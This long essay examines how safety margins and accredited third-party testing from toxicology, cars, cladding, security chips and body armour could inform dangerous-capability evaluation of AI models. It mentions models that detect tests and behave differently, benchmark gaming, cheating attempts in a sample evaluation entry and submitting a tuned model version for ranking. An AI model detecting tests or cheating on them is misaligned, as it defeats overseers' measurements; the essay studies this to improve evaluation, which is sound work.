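Toxicologists can find the highest daily dose that does no visible harm to rats, but they usually can't run the same experiment on people, and more tests on rats can't show how sensitive people are. In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration defended dividing the animal dose by 100. Toxicologists now usually explain this as a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and another ten in case some people are more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the permitted human dose is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 30 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram person.

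The two tens are round numbers with some evidence behind them. Toxicologists have since compared how animals and people absorb, break down and react to many chemicals, and they can replace part of the default factor when they have good data on a particular chemical. The method assumes that smaller doses do less harm and that doses below some threshold do none. Regulators generally don't use it for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, because they can't assume that a harmless dose exists.

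AI evaluators don't have the data to set a similar allowance for dangerous capabilities, even though how test scores relate to real harm is the largest uncertainty. Toxicologists can compare rats and people because they have data on both for many substances. Dividing a hacking score by 100 would not be useful, because evaluators have many test scores but very few measurements of the harm that models with those scores went on to cause.

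A related kind of evidence would be easier to collect. Suppose an evaluator recorded the time horizon it measured for each of 20 models before release, then the longest horizon anyone got from the same model over the following year. If the later figure was less than three times the earlier one for 19 of the 20 models, a factor of three to allow for weak elicitation would have some basis. In toxicological terms, this factor would correct the measured dose, but the dose's effect would still be unknown, so evaluators would still not know which horizon is dangerous.

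### Why programmers have no factor of 1.5

Engineers trust safety factors because they know how the product fails, know that it behaves smoothly between the points they tested, and learn from accidents and inspections when a factor is too small. For example, metal stretches and cracks in familiar ways, and a beam that holds 150 kilograms will hold 100. If a type of bracket keeps breaking in service, investigators can find out why and designers can strengthen it.

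Software lacks at least the second of these. David Parnas, John van Schouwen and Shu Po Kwan explained the difficulty in *Evaluation of Safety-Critical Software* (1990), when nuclear regulators were deciding whether to let computers shut down reactors. A mechanical part can be slightly the wrong size and still work, because small errors usually have small effects. In a program, a single wrong character can cause a complete failure. This also undermines testing. A program may handle the inputs 10 and 30 correctly but crash at 20 because somebody made a mistake in a special rule for 20. Nor can a programmer add a safety margin by writing 50 per cent more code, the way a designer can by ordering thicker steel for a bracket.

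Redundancy is the usual alternative to making parts stronger. Ricky Butler and George Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) examines redundancy in software, where several teams can write the same program separately and let the versions vote, so that one team's mistake does no harm. The calculated reliability depends on how often the versions fail in the same way at the same time. Measuring this at the very low failure rates that aviation requires would take about as long as testing the whole system directly.

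Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the limits of testing in another way the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and nobody has any other information about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Someone who wants a 99 per cent chance can rely on it for only about ten more hours, which is a safety factor of about 100 on time. Calculating this factor doesn't require knowing how the program fails, but it assumes that neither the program nor its use will change.

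#### Whether this applies to learned models

Language models have not behaved more smoothly than conventional programs in their individual answers, even though they learn from data and nobody writes special rules for particular inputs. Some agents in Princeton University's tests coped well with broken tools but had trouble with a reworded request. Unlike a beam, an agent that passes a hard test may therefore fail an easier one.

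Averages over many tasks are more predictable than single results. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. An evaluator can therefore reasonably estimate a model's average score at a budget between two tested ones, even though nobody could predict its answer to a particular question. This makes a margin on an overall rate, such as the 5 per cent limit on unsafe answers, easier to defend than a margin on any single behaviour.

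The arguments from 1993 also concern extremely rare failures, and many useful claims about AI are much more modest. Evaluators can also gather evidence faster by running many copies of a model at once. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a 99 per cent chance that one agent will work for a month without failing requires 99 months of failure-free operation. A thousand copies could accumulate that in about three days, if their tasks were varied and representative. But a company that wants the same chance that none of its 10,000 agents will fail in a month would need 990,000 months, which would take the thousand copies more than 80 years.

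In one respect the problem is worse for learned models. Conventional programs have specifications and code that an expert can read, whereas a language model consists of billions of numbers, most of which nobody can interpret. Aviation relies heavily on such specifications and code. Its software standard, DO-178C, requires more checking during development the more serious a failure would be, rather than adding a safety factor.

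The aircraft designer's safety factor therefore applies to AI testing only where increasing some quantity reliably makes the task harder. An evaluator could sensibly test a customer-service system with one and a half times the number of simultaneous users its owner expects, but has no way to make the users' questions one and a half times as confusing.

### Margins in the EU Code and in developers' frameworks

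The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary set of commitments that developers of the most advanced models can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each serious risk, a developer normally has to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

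The Code gives no number for the margin, which must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and take account of several uncertainties. The model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may not have drawn out everything it can do, similar assessments may have been wrong in the past, and people may get around the safeguards or switch them off. A guard band would cover only a small part of this list. The reference to past assessments is the most promising item because it calls for developers to learn from their own errors, as toxicologists did.

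A developer can arguably call any margin appropriate. The Code makes this easier by allowing purely verbal estimates of risk, such as "moderate", because nobody can check how wide the gap is between "moderate" and "high". But any number the drafters chose in 2025 would have been arbitrary. The Code does require each developer to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for releasing a model, including details of the margins it used, so officials at least have something specific to question.

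The frameworks in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks are not much more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It argues that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. But a margin has to be measured from a limit, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. METR's template framework, based largely on a draft of the Code, likewise calls for appropriate margins without specifying their size.

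Stelling and colleagues caution that their scores show whether a company has made a written commitment, and that it may do more or less in practice. Their criteria also suggest a second margin, on the strength of safeguards, because they call for companies to pair each capability threshold with a required safeguard strength. If the threat analysis calls for safeguards that withstand a skilled attacker for 20 hours, a developer could require 40. This is closer to how laboratories rate safes, and an evaluator can test it directly, although the result holds only until someone finds a quicker attack.

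Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic planned to test for dangerous capabilities each time "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the point where its tests would trigger a warning and the point of danger. The reasoning was sound, because a buffer wider than the step between tests gives the company time to react. But Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in later revisions of the policy.

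Developers revise these documents often. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists five frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated between April and September of that year. Frequent revision is understandable in a young field, but a margin offers little protection if the developer can move the limit when a model gets close to it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards without any company breaking its commitments. The Code does at least require developers to log what they change in a framework and why.

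### How long a margin on capability lasts

Suppose a developer judges that hacking becomes dangerous once a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 30 hours, and its best model manages 20. The margin is a factor of 1.5, the same as for an airliner. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the time until the developer's models reach 30 hours is

4 × log₂(1.5) = 2.3 months

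or about ten weeks. An airliner's wing has the same factor, but the loads on it do not double three times a year. The next table shows how long other factors would last at this pace and at a slower one.

| Factor between measured capability and limit | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 23 months |
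| 100 | 27 months | 47 months |

At the faster pace, even the toxicologists' factor of 100 would be used up in a little over two years. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, the experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years. Two years at that pace is six doublings, or a 64-fold increase, which is a good reason not to write a fixed number into the Code.

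Aircraft engineers face a similar problem with cracks in metal. They estimate how fast a crack grows and schedule inspections so that a crack too small to notice at one inspection can't become dangerous before the next. If AI capability doubles every four months, a developer that tests every three months needs a safety factor of 1.7 to cover growth between tests. It also has to allow for measurement error. METR's estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol had an upper bound of 40 hours, 3.5 times as long. Multiplying 1.7 by 3.5 gives a factor of about six, so the developer with a limit of 30 hours would have to act when it measured five hours. This factor doesn't cover weak elicitation or a limit set in the wrong place.

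A developer could object that a factor of six would restrict its models long before they were dangerous. It can reduce the factor by testing more often or measuring more precisely. It could also use the margin to decide when to take precautions, such as stronger safeguards and closer monitoring, without stopping work on the model. Assuming smooth growth is optimistic, because a single release can skip several months of the trend.

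The European Commission's Code already requires developers to produce the information needed to set an expiry date for a safety margin. They have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached so far. When they justify a release, they also have to describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A developer could combine these into a statement that its margin is valid until, say, 1 March or until it trains a model with twice the computing power, whichever comes first.

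The calculation so far applies to a developer's successive models. A single model's abilities don't double every four months after training, but its margin still shrinks as people build better harnesses and computing gets cheaper. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can test again and withdraw the model when the margin is gone. If anyone can download the model, the margin at release has to cover every later improvement in tools for as long as people keep copies.

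## How accredited testing has performed for cars, building products, security chips and body armour

Other industries have relied on recognised laboratories for decades, so their records show how such testing can go wrong. Some cars, cladding panels, security chips and police vests passed official tests and went on sale, but later turned out to perform worse than their test results or certificates suggested.

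### Cars

A carmaker that wants to sell a new model in the European Union needs approval from a national authority. It can choose the authority of any member state, and it pays a testing company that the authority has designated to run or witness the tests. To measure carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, the testers put the car on rollers in a laboratory and drive it through a fixed schedule of speeds. EU law limits the average official CO2 emissions of the cars each manufacturer sells, so manufacturers benefit from low results.

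*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compares cars' official CO2 figures with their emissions on the road. The study, done for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, used fuel records that German drivers had entered on a website and readings from meters fitted to about 8 million cars. The EU began replacing its old test with a more realistic one in 2017.

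| Type of car and test | Source of road data | Year of registration | CO2 above official value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid, old test | Drivers' records | 2001 | 4% |
| | Drivers' records | 2016 | 37% |
| Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid, new test | Drivers' records | 2018 | 8% |
| | Drivers' records | 2021–2023 | 11–12% |
| | On-board meters | 2023 | 19% |
| Plug-in hybrid, new test | On-board meters | 2021 | 265% |
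| | On-board meters | 2023 | 401% |

The size of the gap depends on the data used. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2017) combined 14 sources and put it at about 9 per cent in 2001 and 42 per cent in 2016. Both figures are higher, but the rise is the same 33 percentage points. For cars registered in 2021, the European Commission's figures were 23.7 per cent for petrol and 18.1 per cent for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*.

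Much of the gap's growth under the old test probably did not require fraud. The rules let carmakers start with a fully charged battery, for example, and choose tyres that rolled easily. An engine setting that saved fuel only at the test's gentle speeds improved the official figure as much as one that saved fuel at every speed. The new test removed most of the gap, but the gap soon began to grow again. Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2023 the official emissions of new cars, excluding zero-emission ones, fell by 16 per cent, while their emissions on the road fell by 1 per cent.

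Plug-in hybrids have the largest gap because their official figure depends on an assumption about how much people drive on battery power. Suppose a car emits 160 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the formula assumes that drivers use the battery for 85 per cent of their distance, the official figure is 24 grams. If they actually use it for 25 per cent, the car emits 120 grams, five times the official figure, even though the laboratory measured everything correctly. The EU corrected the formula in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027, but *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections.

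#### Volkswagen

Volkswagen went further than exploiting loose rules by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced this in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

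Regulators had tested these cars for years without noticing the fraud. It came to light after researchers at West Virginia University, with ICCT funding, put portable instruments in a few diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The researchers did not need to know that the software existed, because they measured the same pollutant outside the test conditions it was designed to detect.

Since 2017, the EU has required new models to pass a road test for nitrogen oxides as well. Regulators at first allowed road emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, then cut this to 1.43 times and later to 1.1. The margin is partly there to allow for error in the portable instruments, and this guard band favours the manufacturer. Roadside measurements have generally found much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under these rules than from earlier ones. The road test sets no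 limit for CO2, which may be one reason the CO2 gap has persisted.

#### The comparison with AI

AI developers can exploit a fixed test in both ways. Training on tasks that resemble a public benchmark can raise the score by more than the ability it is supposed to measure, much like tuning an engine to the test's speeds. A model that detects a test and behaves differently is closer to the Volkswagen case, although it may have learned to do so without anyone intending it. Replacing the benchmark helps for a time, as the new car test did, but developers then optimise for the new one.

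The fuel meters are the better idea to borrow. An evaluator could take a random sample of a chatbot's real conversations each month and compare the error rate with the one measured before release. This would be harder than reading a meter, because logs don't record which answers were wrong and users may not want outsiders to read their conversations.

The ICCT also wants the EU to tighten a manufacturer's future CO2 targets if its gap grows. An AI regulator could do the same. Suppose a chatbot gave unsafe answers 20 per cent more often in use than in tests one year, and 50 per cent more often the next. The regulator would then lower a test limit of 5 per cent to 4 per cent (5 × 1.2 / 1.5) to keep the same protection in use.

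### Building products

A fire in June 2017 at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread so quickly mainly because of the panels on the outside walls, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024). Each panel had 3 millimetres of polyethylene, which burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium.

The French company Arconic made the panels and sold them in Britain with a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA). The company BRE ran large-scale fire tests on walls containing insulation from the manufacturers Kingspan and Celotex. Manufacturers were the paying customers of both the BBA and BRE, and UKAS, the national accreditation body, accredited both.

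#### Tests of something else

Installers could rivet the panels flat to a frame or have them folded into hollow trays called cassettes. Arconic commissioned French fire tests of both forms in December 2004, and the cassettes did far worse. The fire certificates Arconic gave the BBA covered only the riveted form, but Grenfell Tower had cassettes. After the fire, UKAS assessors reviewed the BBA's file on the panels and reported that appropriate test data supported the BBA's certificate, without noticing that the data for cassettes was missing.

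Some test results were for a different product from the one being sold. In July 2006, Arconic's British sales representative told senior colleagues that a fire certificate from 1997 did not apply to the panels they were selling, and that the company had been handing out such certificates to see whether customers would be satisfied. Kingspan withdrew several of its BRE test reports in 2020 because the insulation tested was not representative of what it sold. Arconic disputes the criticism of its conduct and said, in a statement printed in Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report*, that the panels were safe to use as a building material and that it had not misled any certification body.

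AI developers can make the same substitution more easily, since producing a slightly different version of a model takes little work. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in a public ranking of chatbots, but released a different version for download. People can also use a chatbot's result as evidence about an agent built on the same model, which is rather like using the riveted panel's certificate for the cassette.

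#### An average that could hide the worst panel

The European fire test used at least three specimens and based the classification on their average. If the average was too high, the laboratory could test two more, discard the highest and lowest of the five results, and average the rest.

Suppose the limit is 120 on some scale of fire growth, and three specimens score 60, 80 and 250. The average is 130, so the product fails. The laboratory tests two more, which score 90 and 100. It then discards the lowest score, 60, and the highest, 250, which came from the panel that burned most fiercely. The other three average 90, so the product passes.

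A rule like this makes sense if a faulty burner caused the odd result, but it is dangerous if one panel in five really burns that fiercely. An accredited laboratory had to follow the rule in either case. AI evaluators who hope that engineers always report worst cases should therefore check each standard before copying it.

#### What the accreditation body missed

UKAS's policy was to witness each kind of test at least once every four years, and it planned to watch BRE's large-scale fire tests every year from 2011 to 2016. The Inquiry found that UKAS witnessed one test between 2008 and 2016. On that visit, in 2016, its assessors recorded that BRE had no formal written procedure for the test. UKAS assessed the BBA's certification of wall and cladding products once in the same period, in 2009.

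UKAS rarely made unannounced visits and could check only a sample of each organisation's work. For the rest, it relied on BRE and the BBA to audit themselves and report serious mistakes. BRE's internal audits were inadequate from 2012 to 2016. The BBA learned in 2014 that its certificate for Kingspan's insulation contained a serious error about fire performance, but did not tell UKAS. When UKAS reviewed the BBA's work after the fire, the lead assessor was a former BBA employee. UKAS's rules allowed this because he had left five years earlier and they required a gap of only two years.

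Some of the tests may still have been sound. In 2021, a UKAS assessor re-examined BRE's tests of Kingspan's insulation and found no evidence that the laboratory had performed them incorrectly, although its documentation and internal audits were weak. UKAS withdrew his report after BRE objected, and the Inquiry thought UKAS was generally too trusting.

Kalkar and colleagues propose random checks of finished evaluations, which would allow closer supervision of AI evaluators than this at little cost. BRE had to build and burn a test wall several metres high, but an AI evaluator can save every command and answer for an assessor to review later. It would then not matter that the evaluator knew when a visit was coming. The assessor would still have to be willing to challenge the people under review, who might be former colleagues.

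#### What changed

Accurate testing did not protect people when officials ignored the results. In 2001, a government-commissioned test of panels with polyethylene cores gave what the Inquiry calls "striking results", but the responsible department neither published them nor warned the industry. Builders could keep relying on an older classification based on small-scale tests until after the fire.

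The government banned combustible materials on the outside of new high-rise homes in 2018 and created a national regulator for construction products in 2021. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) proposes that every British body that tests or certifies construction products should need a licence from the regulator, which would also oversee UKAS. Accreditation would count as evidence for a licence but would not be enough by itself, because it does not show whether the products are safe.

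Nobody can yet say whether these reforms have worked. The Ministry wants more evidence from UKAS that its own changes since the fire have worked. Ministers were still considering responses to the white paper in late November 2026, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026).

### Security chips

Passports, bank cards and the small security keys people use to log in to computers contain chips that store secret codes. Many of these chips have a certificate under Common Criteria, an international scheme for checking the security of computer products. The manufacturer pays an approved laboratory to examine the chip, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In Germany, that body is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which is unrelated to the British standards company BSI.

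Laboratories rate security chips by how much effort an attacker would need, giving each possible attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. An attack that takes a specialist several months with costly instruments scores much higher than one an amateur could manage in a weekend. A chip can get the top rating only if the laboratory finds no practical attack within reach of a highly capable attacker.

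In 2024, a security researcher disclosed a flaw in software that the chipmaker Infineon supplied with many of its chips. Anyone with physical possession of an affected device could recover its secret codes and copy it. The flaw had existed for about 14 years. According to Nitrokey, which sells competing security keys, the affected chips and software had been through about 80 evaluations that assumed the two highest levels of attacker effort.

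The practical danger was limited. Swissbit, which makes some of the affected keys, rated the severity at 4.9 out of 10 in its *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024), because an attacker needs the device, specialised equipment and advanced expertise. But the certificates were supposed to guarantee resistance to well-equipped experts. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some BSI-certified products apparently had the flaw and met the security criteria again only with updated software. Owners of devices that can't be updated have to replace them or accept the risk.

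The 80 evaluations are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they were probably not independent. If each had a separate 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it was 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2 per cent. It is more likely that the evaluations shared a blind spot. The laboratories were examining related products and probably looked for similar kinds of attack. The scheme also lets them reuse earlier results for parts that have not changed, which saves money but carries any earlier oversight into the new certificate.

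Many AI products likewise run on a few underlying models. If 80 evaluators tested 80 applications of one model with the same published list of attacks, their agreement would be little evidence of how the model handles an attack that isn't on the list. A regulator would learn more if it set aside part of the budget for a few teams to start from scratch without seeing earlier findings.

A rating based on the effort an attack takes, like the number of minutes a safe can resist a break-in, suits AI safeguards, but a chip's rating applies only to a specific product. BSI's (2024) certificate for an Infineon chip lists the hardware versions and design stage it covers and is valid until March 2027. An AI safeguard may need a new rating within weeks, because an attacker can try a public chatbot thousands of times from home, whereas someone who has broken one security key usually has to get hold of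 the next one to break it too.

### Body armour

The US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), part of the Department of Justice, sets the standard for police vests. A manufacturer pays an approved laboratory to shoot at samples, and the laboratory now also needs accreditation under a national programme. To pass, a vest has to stop the bullets and limit the dent they make in a block of clay behind it, usually to 44 millimetres, because a deep dent would mean serious injury to the wearer.

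In 2003, a bullet pierced a police officer's vest in Forest Hills, Pennsylvania. The vest was fairly new, complied with the standard, and should have stopped the bullet. It contained Zylon, a strong, light fibre that weakens when exposed to heat, moisture or light. The attorney general ordered the National Institute of Justice to examine new and used Zylon vests and to review the testing programme (National Institute of Justice, 2005).

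Laboratories had until then tested only new vests. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ) began its investigation with 20 heavily used vests, all of certified models and still under warranty. Police1's *Preliminary Test Results from the Dept. of Justice Body Armor Safety Initiative* reprints a warning that this sample was too small to support statistical conclusions. NIJ then tested 103 used vests from police agencies across the country, firing six shots at each. NIJ's *Body armor research and evaluation results regarding Zylon based bullet resistant* armour reports that bullets went through 60 of them. Of the 43 that stopped every bullet, 91 per cent had dents deeper than the limit for new vests. Correctional News' *Companies Halt Use of Zylon In Body Armor, Offer Replacements* (2005) reports that only four of the 103 met the standard.

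The vests were made with a safety margin, but wear and exposure used it up. Yarn from the back of the Forest Hills vest was up to 30 per cent weaker than new yarn. One manufacturer sold an extra panel to strengthen vests already in use, but the upgrade kits that NIJ tested did not appear to make old vests perform as well as new ones.

The National Institute of Justice never fully explained the Forest Hills failure. It artificially weakened new vests to match the condition of the officer's vest and, according to its *Body Armor Safety Initiative*, fired 192 shots at 32 panels without a penetration. If the shots were independent, the 3/n rule puts the chance of a penetration below about 1.6 per cent per shot. Either the officer was extremely unlucky or the artificial ageing missed something important. AI evaluators who try to recreate a failure in a test environment can expect the same difficulty.

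#### Testing worn vests

NIJ changed its requirements in 2005, and manufacturers stopped using Zylon. Under the standard it published in 2008, laboratories tumble some vests in a hot, humid drum for ten days before shooting at them. They use slightly slower bullets on these vests than on new ones, so the standard allows a limited loss of strength.

The 2008 standard also uses statistics to limit bad results. No bullet may go through the vest in the main series of shots. If any dent is deeper than 44 millimetres, the vest can pass only if no dent is deeper than 50 millimetres and the results give 95 per cent confidence that at least 80 per cent of all dents would be within 44 millimetres. In a separate test, the laboratory fires at a range of speeds, including some fast enough to go through the vest, and estimates the chance of penetration at the rated speed.

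Of the four industries, body armour has the test closest to what advocates of worst-case reporting want. It exposes vests to bad conditions and sets both a tolerance limit for ordinary results and an absolute limit for the worst one. No failure on the scale of Zylon seems to have come to light since. That is encouraging but weak evidence that the test works, because few vests are shot at and police agencies rarely test old ones.

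A language model doesn't wear out like a fibre, but the conditions it runs in change as its owner connects new tools and conversations get longer. An evaluator could imitate some of this by testing the model late in a long conversation, with faulty tools and a cluttered memory. When NIJ designed its drum, it could collect used vests and see how they had deteriorated. AI evaluators would similarly need records of real use to know which conditions to imitate.

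### Evidence that testing prevents harm

These four industries attract attention because their products failed. When a laboratory rejects a flammable panel and the manufacturer drops it, there is no fire for newspapers to report. Suppose accredited laboratories test 100 dangerous products and reject 90. The other ten are certified, go on sale and cause accidents. Every dangerous product the public hears about will then have a certificate, even though testing kept 90 of the 100 off the market.

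The other cases come from a list of scandals, so they can't show how often accredited testing fails. The car figures can, because they cover millions of ordinary cars. They also include some of the best evidence of benefit. Measured from drivers' records, the gap fell from 37 per cent in the 2016 cars to 8 per cent in the 2018 cars under the new test. That result supports better test design more than accreditation, since carmakers were still paying the testers.

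The vest investigation prevented some failures in the field. Bullets penetrated 60 vests in laboratory tests rather than while police officers were wearing them, and agencies could replace other vests of the same kind. The strongest evidence on the effect of changing who hires and pays the tester is still the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

#### What happens without testing

In 1937, an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous liquid related to antifreeze, and sold it as a syrup. The law didn't require a safety test, and the company didn't do one. More than 100 people died, many of them children, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. A simple test by the company's own staff would have revealed the danger, so the case supports testing, but not necessarily by accredited outsiders.

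British construction products come closer to a direct comparison. The Ministry estimates that about 37 per cent of the market falls under existing product regulations, with a plausible range of 29 to 61 per cent. If testing and certification work, products in that part should fail less often than similar products outside it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it would be difficult to interpret because regulators may have regulated the riskier products first. The national regulator has also found widespread non-compliance among external fire doors and heat-treated glass, both of which are regulated.

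Testing can also do harm if it makes buyers less careful. According to the Inquiry, certificates had become a powerful marketing tool by the time of the Grenfell refurbishment. Arconic's certificate for its panels went from the company to the cladding contractor, and then to the main contractor and the architect. A designer with no certificate might have asked how the panels burned. The Inquiry's evidence can't show how often this happens, but any estimate of testing's benefit should account for it.

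A direct comparison between tested and untested AI models would be close to useless at present. Suppose 20 leading models get outside testing and 20 do not, and that without testing, one model in ten has a serious incident. Even if testing halved that risk, we would expect one incident among the tested models and two among the untested, a difference that chance could easily produce. It would take years to get enough models for a better comparison, and by then both the models and the tests would have changed.

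Evaluators could document the failures they help prevent by recording, for each evaluation, the serious problems they found before release, whether the developer already knew about them, and whether it fixed them. An independent body could publish the totals without naming companies or describing unfixed weaknesses. There would be reason to doubt the scheme's value if outside evaluators mostly reported problems that developers already knew about. If they regularly found serious new ones that developers then fixed, the scheme's supporters would have better evidence than most of the older industries can offer.

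## What a test report must state, how long it holds and who may read it

The fire certificates for the cladding on Grenfell Tower covered only panels riveted flat, but the tower's panels were folded into trays. A test report can prevent this kind of mistake only if it states exactly what the laboratory tested and the people who rely on the result can read it.

### What an accredited laboratory reports

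ISO/IEC 17025 specifies what an accredited laboratory's report must contain. For a test of lead in drinking water, the report must identify the sample, the method, the date and the person who authorised the results. It must also state any conditions that affect the reading and anything the laboratory added to, left out of or changed in the method. It gives the uncertainty if that matters to how the customer will use the result. If the report declares that the water meets a legal limit, it must name the limit and the decision rule, including any guard band.

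The laboratory must also mark information that came from the customer. This matters more for AI, because an evaluator who tests a model over the internet usually learns the version from the developer and can't check it. Many laboratories also forbid reproducing the report except in full, so that a client can't quote a good result without its conditions. The widely shared comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with an older model's 7.8 per cent would have broken that rule because it left out the harnesses.

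A test report must keep opinions separate from results, and proposals for AI differ on how far an evaluator's opinions should go. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow from business accounting and include recommendations for improving the system. They tried their approach on a tool that tags business documents and one that allocates housing assistance. Kalkar and colleagues would have the evaluator describe a serious problem and the evidence that would show the company had fixed it, but leave the repair to the company. This is safer if the same evaluator will do the retest, because an evaluator who designed the repair would have a reason to find that it works.

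### The STREAM standard

AI developers' reports often omit details that a water laboratory would have to include. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria, chosen after consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each it meets partly.

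Many of the criteria resemble the laboratory's list. The developer must state the model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of questions, and who or what marked the answers. All of this must appear in one document so that readers don't have to piece it together from several papers.

Other criteria go further, because nobody has settled what an AI score means. The developer must state what kind of attacker it is worried about, which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before testing. In one example, science undergraduates average 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory problems. The developer registers in advance that a model score below that would be strong evidence that the model can't give expert-level help, while a higher score would only call for more tests. The developer must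 also report how long it had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

STREAM covers only reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could meet the standard while describing a badly flawed test. This limit is reasonable because readers who know what a developer did can criticise it, but a high STREAM score is not evidence that a model is safe.

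#### Mean and maximum scores

STREAM lets evaluators choose which summary statistics to report if they justify the choice. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative in most cases. The mean describes typical behaviour. The maximum matters because a single dangerous answer could do great harm, and because it may indicate what the model will do regularly with a better harness.

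The maximum score depends heavily on the number of runs. In one example, a model averages 47.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points between runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs will be about 57 per cent on average, and the best of 100 about 68. STREAM requires the number of runs only for full credit, so a report can comply partially without it. Readers cannot interpret a maximum without that number, so stating it ought to be a minimum requirement.

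### The NIST draft and the Canadian guide

NIST's AI 800-2 covers automated tests of language models more generally. NIST published it as a draft on 30 January 2026, took comments until 31 March, and does not appear to have issued a final version. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), which still links to the draft and leaves the interpretation of results outside its scope.

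According to Princeton University, the draft tells evaluators to quantify uncertainty and warns that the calculation may omit influences such as prompt format. It also says they should consider publishing results for each question as well as totals, and should qualify their claims. The draft lists releasing transcripts, which are full records of what an agent did, as an emerging practice. Princeton's researchers would make their release a precondition for safety evaluations of agents, because a final score doesn't show which rules an agent broke.

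*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), says evaluators should disclose any relationship with the developer and give a confidence interval for almost every score.

### A specimen entry

An entry for one hacking test of a fictional model, Heron 3, might look like this. The test measures a dangerous ability, so the highest score is the worst result.

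| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item tested | Heron 3, build of 14 September, with refusals switched off. The developer states that it otherwise matches the released version. The laboratory could not check this. |
| Method | 104 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges, ten attempts at each. Harness version 2.3, with a command line but no internet access. |
| Deviations | The laboratory dropped four challenges that had missing files, leaving 100. |
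| Budget | 10 million tokens per attempt, then a second series with 50 million |
| Typical result | 31% of attempts succeeded with the smaller budget (95% range 24–38%) and 42% with the larger (35–49%). |
| Worst result | The model solved 58 challenges at least once with the smaller budget and 71 with the larger. Its best complete runs solved 36 and 47. |
| Uncertainty | The ranges allow for chance and the choice of challenges, but not for the choice of harness. Scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, so all results are lower bounds. |
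| Cheating | 12 of 2,000 attempts, counted as failures |
| Verdict | Not a pass. The limit is an average of 45% with the larger budget. The rule, fixed on 1 September, requires the whole range to lie below the limit. |
| Not tested | Defended networks, groups of agents, help given to a human hacker, further training, the released version's safeguards |
| Retest | By 14 December, or sooner if the developer changes the weights or tools |

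The entry gives two kinds of maximum. The first is the best complete run, which is what STREAM's example reports. For Heron 3, that would be 36 challenges with the smaller budget. The second is the number of challenges that the model solved at least once, which is 58. This number would matter more to an attacker who can keep trying until something works.

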